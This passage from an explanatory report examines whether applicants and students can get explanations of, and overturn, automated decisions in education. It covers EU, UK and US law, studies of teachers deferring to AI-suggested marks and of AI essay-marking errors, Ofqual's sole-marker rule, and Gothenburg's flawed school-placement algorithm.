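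The Act exempts systems that do only minor jobs, such as translating application documents or averaging marks a teacher has already given. The exemption does not cover profiling, which means using a computer to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or behaviour.

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with that rule. Software that monitors an online exam for cheating is high-risk, but the Commission considers software exempt if a human supervisor uses it to confirm an existing suspicion from the student's keystrokes. Yet judging from a student's behaviour whether she cheated looks very much like profiling. Software that checks homework for plagiarism is outside the list because nobody is sitting a test, though a false report can do a student just as much harm. The Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive, and they do not include models that predict dropout,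 so a school with a model like Wisconsin's would have to work out whether suggesting whom to help counts as steering a pupil's education.

Simple formulas may also fall outside the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its preamble excludes systems that just carry out rules written entirely by people, so the Dutch student-grant rule, for example, would probably not count as AI.

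### Duties on vendors and colleges

A vendor of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, test its accuracy, design it so that people can oversee it, and give the college instructions for using it. The vendor must also write a technical file for regulators and the bodies that certify products. Because the file is meant for them, Marta has no right to read it.

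The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the college's duties. The college must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, so Marta's college would now have to mention the model. A public college may not use a system that is not registered in the EU's database.

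Public colleges must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. So must private bodies that provide public services, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education as an example. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to cover who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. The college sends the results to a regulator. It may, but need not, consult students' representatives while preparing the assessment.

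The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles Marta herself to ask for an explanation if a college bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The college must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so she could still ask for an explanation even though the officer signed it.

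It does not entitle her to the model's weights or error rates, or to have her application reconsidered. The duty to explain falls on the college, not the vendor. A college that understood its scores as little as Centennial College did would first have to get an explanation from its vendor.

### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law known as the "digital omnibus", came into force a week before that date and postponed them.

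| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in education | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias | In force since July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but perhaps not for any system now in use |
| Duties on vendors and colleges for high-risk educational systems | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
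| The same duties for older, unchanged systems meant for public authorities | Due by 2 August 2030 |
| The same duties for other older, unchanged systems | No date |

The delay happened largely because the technical standards that tell vendors how to comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

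The omnibus postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth chapter and kept its original date. However, another clause exempts the operators of any high-risk system already in use when the third chapter takes effect, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use today will meet that description. Read literally, the clause means that Marta has a right to an explanation but no college has to honour it yet. A court might read the clause more narrowly, since it seems odd to bring a right into force and exempt everyone from it, but she would be unwise to rely on that.

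Under this clause, a vendor that has put even one copy of its product on the market before December 2027 can go on selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A private college could use such a product indefinitely, while a public one would have until 2030. Vendors retrain their models regularly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

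The EU AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. EPALE, an EU website for adult educators, gives two examples of banned uses: measuring students' attention through emotion recognition and detecting anxiety in an admission test. Exam software may still track candidates' eyes to check whether they are reading hidden notes, as long as it doesn't infer emotions from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban is narrower than the Act's general definition of emotion recognition, so a school can't assume that everything under that definition is illegal.

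The omnibus also loosened the kind of privacy restriction that made the Dutch grant rule hard to check for ethnic bias. Vendors and colleges may now use data on ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if no other data would suffice and they delete the ethnicity data afterwards. This is optional for systems that are not high-risk, and for colleges that only use a high-risk system.

### When a score counts as a decision

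For now, Marta's best rights in the EU come from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to public and private bodies since 2018. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the personal data a college holds about her, normally within a month. That includes the score. It probably also includes any notes on her application, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data.

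Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 also gives people subject to these decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

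All of this depends on the word "solely". In 2023 the Court of Justice considered it in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained in general terms how its scoring worked, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court saw that this would leave her unable to get an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA denied making the decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

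The case was about credit, but its reasoning fits admissions well. If Marta's college rejects nearly everyone who scores below 50, the score has effectively decided her case, no matter who signed the list. European data protection regulators take a similar view of token checks. Their guidance, first adopted in 2017, requires oversight by someone who has the authority to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, which is hard to do in 18 seconds.

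Whether an applicant should ask the college or the vendor for an explanation depends on the contract between them. SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, so it was responsible for its scores. But an admissions vendor often processes applications only on a college's instructions. In that case the college is responsible under the GDPR, and the vendor can refer applicants there.

### How much of the logic she can have

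In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough. It would be acceptable, for example, to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

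Marta might learn from this that one more science course would have raised her score from 41 to 53. She could use that to reapply or to point out that the college had missed a course on her transcript. She still wouldn't know whether science courses predict who becomes a good nurse, or whether the model often underrates applicants like her.

Under the same ruling, a company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret, and a country can't pass a law that always puts trade secrets first. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or information about other people, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what to disclose. This could help an applicant whose result depended on a ranking, because the authority could check her place against everyone else's without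 showing her their files.

If the officer had read Marta's application properly and used the score as one piece of evidence among several, Article 22 would probably not apply. She could still get her data, but her right to learn the logic behind the score would be doubtful. Article 86 of the AI Act, which is designed as a fallback, could eventually fill this gap. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms, notes that it matters only where the GDPR does not already provide an explanation.

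The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a bill, separate from the AI omnibus, that would reword Article 22 to clarify when organisations may automate decisions.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a person to intervene if asked. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

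The Act also replaces "solely" with a clearer test, under which a decision is automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Marta could argue that approving 400 names in two hours was not meaningful involvement. She could cite the SCHUFA ruling, but British courts don't have to follow EU judgments made after 2020.

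These rules cover schools, universities, exam boards and companies, whether public or private. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is much narrower. Under it, public bodies should publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, describing its purpose, its data and how staff oversee it. Government policy makes the standard compulsory for central departments and national agencies that deal with the public. It therefore covers the Department for Education and Ofqual, and a repeat of the 2020 grading formula would need a record. Schools, universities and the exam boards that mark the papers do not have to publish these records, although Ofqual separately bars the boards from using AI as the sole marker.

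Marta could partly get round this with a freedom of information request, which most British universities must answer. She could ask for her university's contract with the vendor or its own assessment of the tool. The university could withhold material whose release would harm the vendor's commercial interests if it judged that the public interest favoured secrecy.

### Colorado, California and federal law

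In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions, but it replaced that law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law, signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

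Colorado's rewritten AI law covers education, among other areas, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the main protections as disclosure, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, a right to correct data and meaningful human review. These protections are not limited to Colorado residents. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* quotes the law as covering anyone whose opportunity "in Colorado" is being evaluated, which would seem to include an applicant from Ohio.

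"Materially influence" is a broader test than "solely", which helps Marta, because a score can influence a decision even when a person really makes it. But Alston & Bird says the definitions are complex and interlinked, and that regulators or courts may have to work out what they mean. Colorado's new law also drops the old law's requirements that organisations take steps against discrimination by their systems and carry out impact assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

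California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover admissions and require businesses to give people advance notice, an explanation on request and, in some cases, the right to opt out. They apply when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They don't apply if a person who can interpret the tool's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This is the most specific definition of human involvement in any of these laws, and Marta's admissions officer would almost certainly not meet it.

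California's privacy law applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size. The University of California is public and Stanford is non-profit, so neither has to comply. The rules will apply to some commercial colleges and training companies but to hardly any selective universities.

Federal law gives rejected college applicants very little right to an explanation. The main student privacy law lets students inspect their education records, but it does not cover people who applied to a college and never attended. Civil rights laws forbid colleges that receive federal money to discriminate by race, sex or disability, but do not require them to explain how a model works. In November 2024 the Department of Education's civil rights office published examples of how AI in schools might break these laws. One was a detector of AI-written text that wrongly flags work by English learners more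 often than work by native speakers.

The government has since moved away from cases of this type, in which a neutral tool has unequal effects. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give them low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed this kind of liability from its own rules on race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling already prevented individuals from bringing such cases about race under the law behind those rules. They can still sue over intentional discrimination, but intent is hard to prove when nobody outside the vendor has seen the model.

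### A treaty for 46 countries

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires countries to ensure that people whose human rights an AI system may significantly affect can get enough information to contest decisions it made or "substantially informed". The requirement can therefore still apply when a person signs off on the decision. The EU, Britain and the United States signed, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it, and they can choose how to apply its principles to private companies.

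The organisation has also worked specifically on schools. In 2022 it published a report by Wayne Holmes and other education researchers, who found little independent evidence that AI products for schools were effective or safe. In 2023 education ministers backed work on a legal instrument for AI in education, and a preparatory study followed in 2024. The AI Act treats a school like any other customer for a risky product, whereas an instrument of this kind could start from children's rights and from what a tool does for learning. None of this work gives Marta a legal rule to cite in a letter to her college.

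### Marta's letter

Her position in December 2026 looks like this:

| Where the college is | What she can demand now | What changes later | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Her data and score. If the model effectively decided, also its logic and usually a human review | Notice of the model and an explanation even if a person decided | Showing that the officer's check was nominal |
| UK | Her data and score. If no person was meaningfully involved, also a human review and a chance to contest | No change scheduled | The same |
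| Colorado | Nothing specific to automated decisions | Explanation, correction and human review from 1 January 2027 | Showing that the score materially influenced the result |
| California | Her data, if the college is a for-profit business | Notice and explanation from 1 January 2027, from the same businesses | Most colleges are exempt |
| Most other US states | No general right to an explanation | Depends on the state | She cannot see enough to prove discrimination |

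In Europe she should first write to the college to ask for her data, and ask whether a model scored her application, what the score was and who reviewed it. If the college replies that a member of staff made the decision, she will find that hard to dispute, because the college holds the best evidence against it, the record of how long the officer spent on each file. Her own data might include the time her rejection was approved, but she wouldn't know that 399 others went through in the same two hours. A data protection authority could find out, if it had the staff to investigate a complaint from one applicant.

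The college therefore has some reason to add a brief human check, which may take the decision outside the strictest rules. A check that met California's definition would take much longer. If each file took ten minutes, reviewing the 400 rejections would take nearly 67 hours instead of two, and the college would lose much of the saving that led it to buy the model.

### Too weak or too costly?

BEUC, which represents consumer associations across Europe and campaigned for Article 86, wants explanations that people can act on. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, BEUC (2026) argues that without them people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions, and the organisations using AI escape proper scrutiny. The current law does badly by that standard, since Article 86 may not bind anyone yet and covers only the "main elements" of a decision. Marta might be told something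 she could already have guessed, such as that her academic record was the main element.

Others think the EU asks too much. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the AI Act for overregulating and for demanding too much of high-risk systems. She considers the omnibus mostly cosmetic because it postponed those demands without reducing them. The EU's legislators conceded part of this in the omnibus, acknowledging that late standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to Goodwin, similar worries about overregulation led Colorado to set up the committee that recommended its new law.

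Cost is a serious objection in education, where a small college may have no lawyer or data scientist, but it is a much stronger objection to some duties than to others. A college needs only one sentence in a letter to tell applicants that a model scored them, and it should correct wrong transcripts anyway. Documenting the training data, testing for bias and assessing the effect on rights require expertise. It makes sense to put most of that work on the vendor, which can do it once for all its customers, and the AI Act largely does so.

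Colorado kept the cheaper duties and dropped the expensive ones. That is a reasonable way to save money, but explanations can't replace audits. Suppose a college's admissions model wrongly rejects mature students twice as often as school-leavers. If the law doesn't require the college or the vendor to check for such a pattern, a thousand applicants could each receive an accurate explanation without any of them learning that the pattern exists.

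## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Many of these laws rely on a person to check the machine's output, which protects people only if the reviewer notices and corrects errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece by showing them marks that were plainly wrong.

### A deliberately wrong mark

Each teacher saw one student's exercise in a subject they taught, with a list showing which of its five answers were right. The exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers had picked. Some teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given this mark, and the others read that an AI grading system had. In one version of the exercise, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the other, only one was right, so the fair mark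 was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

These were the average distances between the teachers' marks and the fair mark:

| Suggested mark | "A colleague gave it" | "An AI gave it" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the mark came from an AI. The average remaining error differed by 0.2 points, or about 14%, before any adjustment. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and usual generosity, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5 points).

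When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference, but the confidence interval (−0.6 to 0.4 points) does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A test that combined both versions did find that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too generous or too harsh.

A third of a point matters little on one exercise. But if an AI marks a whole year group too harshly and reviewers correct a little less of each error, the remaining errors all lower students' marks.

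The table also shows that much of the error survived teachers' review, whoever they thought had made it. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers had a list of which answers were right. Yet when the suggested mark supposedly came from a colleague, their final marks were still an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was too low, and 1.9 points if it was too high. Teachers were especially reluctant to take marks away. Some may have had their own ideas about partial credit. Nobody marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't separate those ideas from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen.

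### Which teachers deferred, and why

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was small and uncertain among older teachers, science teachers and those less sure of their technical skills. Schools might well pick teachers who are confident with technology to supervise a marking system. However, the estimates for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

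After marking, the teachers rated the supposed source of the suggested mark on ability, fairness, good intentions and responsibility, and on whether the teachers could follow its reasoning. Ability ratings had the strongest statistical link to the AI label's effect on harsh marks, followed by responsibility ratings. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, explained the result in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

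The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. A teacher who had just left a harsh mark in place might have rated the marker as able to justify that decision. The reported ratings are also hard to reconcile with the explanation of the 22%, which depends on teachers who saw the AI label having rated the marker as more able. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers considered the human colleague more able than the AI in both versions, though by less when the mark was harsh.

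The teachers deferred to the AI even though they were not enthusiastic about it. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average belief that AI can grade fairly was almost exactly zero, and their average willingness to let it grade was −1. Several wrote that a machine would not know about a pupil's illness or family troubles. A school therefore can't assume that sceptical staff will review the AI's grades carefully.

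The experiment was simpler than real marking. Teachers judged one exercise in an online survey, no pupil's result depended on it, and the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Real reviewers face ambiguous answers, time pressure and fatigue, which could make them rely on the machine more or trust it less. They may also see the AI's reasons or its past accuracy. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a further trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, that addresses some of these gaps. They planned to show about 1,500 teachers either no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short explanation. Some of the AI marks would be right and some wrong. The registry entry lists no results.

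### The errors a reviewer would face

The harm from this kind of deference depends on how often AI marks are wrong, and in which direction. A team led by the University of Cambridge had three AI systems, including the latest versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as of April 2026, mark more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems gave the same class of mark as the human examiners, such as a first or a 2:1, between 35% and 65% of the time, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026). They tended to undervalue the essays examiners had ranked highest and overvalue the weakest. They also gave more credit than examiners did for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences.

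Both companies have released newer models since April, so these percentages may be out of date. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how often two human examiners would have agreed on the same essays. Ofqual's research on English exams suggests that examiners often disagree.

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller study published in August. Researchers gave 50 undergraduate bioscience essays to two versions of ChatGPT, with seven marking criteria and four sets of instructions. ChatGPT gave weak essays higher marks than the human marker had, and strong essays lower ones. In one case the two marks differed by 40 points out of 100. Yet the overall marks matched the human ones fairly well on average, so a department that compared only the averages could have concluded that the system worked.

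Some of these marks would also move towards the middle with a second human marker, because a few of the highest-scoring essays were marked by a generous examiner, and a colleague marking them afresh would usually give a little less. That doesn't explain why the AI systems in the Cambridge-led study were more sensitive to length and vocabulary than people were.

Together with the Greek experiment, these results suggest that human review may leave some of the best students with marks that are too low. Teachers were slower to correct harsh errors when they saw an AI label, and an AI makes a harsh error when it undervalues an excellent essay. Nobody has yet tested this directly with real essays and real AI marks.

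Reviewers may also look for the mistakes a tired examiner would make, such as skipping a page or misjudging an unusual argument, when the machine makes different ones. Williamson cites research in which marking engines built on a language model were more easily fooled than older engines by essays with shuffled words, off-topic essays, and nonsense in complex language. She also notes that without further investigation nobody could tell whether an AI had based a mark on only the first half of an answer. A reviewer who skims a fluent essay and sees a plausible mark has little reason to suspect either problem.

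### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

In September 2023, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark qualifications, to confirm that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marks unfair. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, published by the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, traces the rule to Ofqual's description of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which rules out a machine.

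The rule does not cover programs that follow marking rules set by human experts and cannot adapt beyond them, because Ofqual does not count these as AI. In December 2023, Ofqual also told awarding organisations that using AI alone to supervise exams remotely was unlikely to comply.

Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026. The new summary gives more prominence to efficiency, productivity and economic growth, but the rule did not change. Ofqual said in its notice that "our regulatory approach remains the same". BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces the notice for teachers of deaf pupils.

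The ban on using a machine as the sole marker leaves open how much a person has to do, and it could lead to the kind of token check that Marta's application got. Williamson treats this as an unanswered regulatory question, asking, for example, whether it would be enough for statisticians to monitor the overall pattern of marks without reading any scripts.

Some in the industry want regulators to move faster. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the trade body the e-Assessment Association, points out that human markers also tire, disagree and drift in their standards, which is why exam boards already use moderation and double marking. It describes a project in which AI marks agreed with carefully checked human marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, with lower-confidence responses sent to a person.

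The comparison with imperfect human markers is fair, but the 91% figure means little without details of the questions and the errors. Disagreement on 9% of 20,000 responses would affect 1,800 marks. The safeguard also depends on the system being unsure when it is wrong, because a wrong mark given with confidence would never reach the reviewer. Williamson warns that an AI system's reported confidence does not necessarily match its accuracy.

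### Approve, mark blind or check a sample

The design of a review affects both what it catches and what it costs. Suppose a university has 1,000 essays, and a lecturer needs 12 minutes to mark one properly or two minutes to glance at it. Suppose also that a blind comparison finds 100 essays on which the lecturer and the AI differ widely, and a second lecturer marks those again. (These figures are invented.)

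| Review design | Staff time | What it catches best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at each essay and approve the AI's mark | 33 hours | Absurd marks | The AI's mark becomes the default |
| Read each essay fully, then approve or change the AI's mark | 200 hours | Errors obvious to a careful reader | Anchoring remains, and marking takes as long as before |
| Mark each essay without seeing the AI's mark, then compare | 220 hours | Errors made by only one of the two markers | It misses errors both markers share |
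| Properly mark a random 50 essays | 10 hours | Faults that affect many essays | Most individual errors remain |

Approving the machine's mark is the easiest way to give every essay a human check, and the Greek experiment came closest to testing it. Williamson says reviewing every response properly brings "no efficiency gain", and she lists anchoring and uncritical review among the risks. The university can save time only if reviewers do less than full marking. That may be acceptable for a weekly quiz, where a mistake matters little, but it is a poor safeguard for a final degree mark. Reviewers may also get worse at the job if they stop marking from scratch. Williamson warns that replacing human markers could leave fewer teachers with experience of examining, and an exam board would need those teachers when its system failed.

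Blind marking removes the anchor, because the lecturer commits to a mark before seeing the machine's. In the example, it adds 20 hours to ordinary marking but takes much less time than having two lecturers mark everything, which would take 400 hours. It therefore makes more sense for improving human marking than for replacing it. Virginia Tech uses a version of this to check its essay readers. The Cambridge-led team recommends a similar role for AI, as a "second pair of eyes" that picks out essays for another look, with a person always deciding the final mark.

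The two markers can agree and both be wrong. If both reward long essays, they will agree on an inflated mark and nobody will check it. Systems trained on human marks are particularly at risk because they can learn the markers' habits. When the two disagree, whoever chooses between them might defer to the AI's harsher mark. Hiding which mark came from the AI would remove the effect of the label, but the marks could still anchor that person's judgment. Williamson also recommends tracking whether disagreements affect some groups of students more than others.

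Checking a sample is useful for testing a system but does little to protect an individual student. If the AI has badly mismarked 20 of the 1,000 essays, a random sample of 50 will contain one of them on average and has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. A fault that affects a fifth of the essays would almost certainly show up. The university could improve its chances of finding errors by choosing more essays from the top and bottom of the range, where the two studies found the largest errors, and by having lecturers mark the sample blind.

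It would also need to decide in advance what to do about an error. If staff can explain the bad mark, they can look for other essays with the same problem. They may not be able to explain a language model's mark, and Williamson asks whether a person would then have to mark every response again. Ten hours of checking could turn into 200 hours of marking just before results are due.

Some systems, such as the one in Texas, combine a sample with a search for difficult cases, which go to a person. This concentrates human effort where it may be most useful, but some pupils then get a person's judgement while others get only the machine's. Williamson considers this a risk to fairness unless the question has one clearly right answer.

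Whichever design an institution chooses, it can test its reviewers by copying the Greek experiment. It could add a few deliberately wrong marks to the queue, count how many the reviewers correct, and fix the rest before releasing any results. A university whose staff correct only half of them would know that a reviewer's signature is weak evidence that a mark is right.

### Academic judgement and the student ombudsman

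British universities have a legal reason to care whether human review is genuine. In England and Wales, a student who has finished a university's complaints process can go to the student ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. But the Higher Education Act 2004 bars the ombudsman from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement, so it can't decide whether an essay deserved 68 rather than 58. The courts have long taken a similar view.

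The ombudsman defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A decision does not qualify just because an academic made it. The ombudsman can still examine the facts of a case and whether the process was fair.

In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that AI marking could weaken this protection. He reasons that the protection exists because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. A student can't dispute that view, but she can dispute whether anyone formed one, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. If a lecturer glanced at an AI's mark of 58 and approved it, the university might have no academic judgement to defend.

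In a case summary the ombudsman published in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation and offered a detection tool's result as evidence. The university denied it. The ombudsman found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work. Dickinson points out that this defence becomes harder to use once AI is officially part of marking, because the marker can no longer say that a person did it all.

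His argument follows from the ombudsman's definition, but the 2025 case did not test it because the university said no AI was involved. He goes further than the definition requires when he suggests that an AI first pass saves time only if the academic doesn't really redo the thinking, and that the judgement then stops being the academic's. A lecturer might read the whole essay, agree with the AI's mark of 58 and save time by using its draft feedback. She would have formed a view, even if the AI's mark influenced it. The cases are harder when she reads only part of the essay or changes almost none of several hundred marks.

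Blind marking, in which the lecturer records a mark before seeing the AI's, would give the university much better evidence that an expert had judged the work independently. An approval click shows only that she accepted the AI's mark, and if the log shows that she clicked eight seconds after opening the essay, the student has good reason to ask whether anyone read it.

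## Can the people affected get an automated result overturned?

A student who suspects that nobody read her essay still has to persuade someone to act on that suspicion. She needs to know about the decision and that she can challenge it. She also needs the reasons for the decision, so that she can judge whether a challenge is worth making, and evidence that the result is wrong. Someone with the power to change the result must then look at her evidence. Finally, the remedy has to arrive in time, because a university place offered in November is little use to someone who has started a job.

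Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) found a similar sequence in *Conceptualising Contestability*, which analysed responses to the Australian government's draft ethical principles for AI. Of 116 published submissions, 65 discussed challenges or redress. Submitters who described a process wanted notice, an explanation and a clear route to a review. They said little about what the explanation should contain, and they disagreed about who should carry out the review. Most assumed that the complaints procedures, ombudsmen and courts that already deal with human decisions would also work for automated ones. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they are a poor guide to what the people affected by these decisions want.

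Ordinary appeals work well for a mistake in one person's record, such as a miscount of Dana's absences. If the formula is wrong, her appeal may fix her result but leave everyone else's unchanged. Lyons and colleagues give the example of "robo-debt", a system that Australia used for four years to match welfare payments with tax records. It sent people debt letters and pressed them to prove that they owed nothing. Many people never contested their letters. A tribunal cancelled some of the debts of people who appealed, but the government kept using the system until a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a group, led it to concede that the scheme was unlawful and agree to refunds.

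### Gothenburg's school places

On 30 April 2020, the city of Gothenburg posted its school placements online. About 12,000 children were due to start at a new school that autumn. Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital technology, learned that her son had been placed at a school the family had not chosen. His classmates were going to eight different schools, and four children from the same block were going to four different schools. Kronblad describes this in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025).

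Swedish law gives children the school their parents choose, unless that would deprive another child of a place at a school near home. When a city uses distance to decide between children, it must measure the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's program measured straight-line distance instead and gave too little weight to parents' choices. About 100 children from Majorna, a central district, got places across the river at Lindholmen. They would have had to travel there by tram, bus and boat, although the two areas look close on a map.

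Each of these children also took a place from a child who lived near the school and who then needed a place somewhere else. A family several steps down the chain might receive a plausible letter saying that the local school was full. They could not tell from their own case that it was full of children who should have been at other schools.

In a 2025 article for FEPS, a Brussels think tank, Kronblad says she sent the city about 20 emails asking for the code. The city neither sent it nor issued the formal refusal that a person needs in order to appeal in Sweden. She therefore worked backwards from the placements. If a program repeatedly sends children to schools that are close in a straight line but far by road, it is probably measuring straight-line distance.

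In May 2020 she asked the local administrative court to review the whole process rather than her son's place. If she had won, the city would have had to allocate every place again. She argued that the city had used the wrong distances and neglected parents' choices. She also argued that a computer had made the decisions, which Swedish law did not allow in local government until July 2022. The city replied that the software had only supported its staff, but offered no evidence.

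The court ruled that Kronblad had to "disprove the claims of the authority" and that her analysis of the placements did not do so. The code might have settled the matter, but she didn't have it and the court never asked the city for it. The appeal court declined to hear the case.

She was waiting to hear from Sweden's highest administrative court when the city's auditors published their report in March 2021. They found that the program had measured distances in straight lines, that the city had not given enough weight to parents' choices and that the decisions had in effect been automated. The official who formally made the decisions had not seen them. Some schools' addresses were also wrong. The school authority had ignored warnings from head teachers and from the software's developers. It had made only a few spot checks before releasing the results, partly because it feared that staff might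 be tempted to alter individual placements.

The auditors gave the school board their most serious grade of criticism, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021), though they recommended discharging its members from liability. Kronblad sent the report to the highest court, which refused to hear her appeal and gave no reasons, so no court has ruled on whether the program was lawful. Much of the detail comes from Kronblad, who was the claimant, a parent and a researcher in the case, but the auditors reached the same conclusions on the main facts.

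### Counting the misplaced children

Published counts of affected children vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. The city gave its figures in *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020) and, six weeks later, in *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020). Other counts come from Kronblad's two accounts and from *Tech seminar* (2022), the Stockholm School of Economics' notice for a talk she gave.

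| Number of children | What the figure covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of pupils, or about 1,400 to 1,560 | Got none of the schools they asked for | Göteborgs Stad, May 2020 |
| More than 1,000 | Got a school that a lawfully coded program would not have given them | Stockholm School of Economics |
| About 500 | Received a new decision because their school was too far away or they were entitled to another for some other reason | Göteborgs Stad, July 2020 |
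| 450 | Offered a new place because the first was beyond the city's eight-kilometre limit | Vinge and Fjaestad |
| About 700 | Stayed in the wrong school until the end of lower secondary | FEPS |

The top figure counts disappointed families, including some who were lawfully turned down, because a popular school can fill up under any rule. Only 4% got none of their choices in 2019, when families could list just three schools. They could list five in 2020, which should have made it easier to get one of them.

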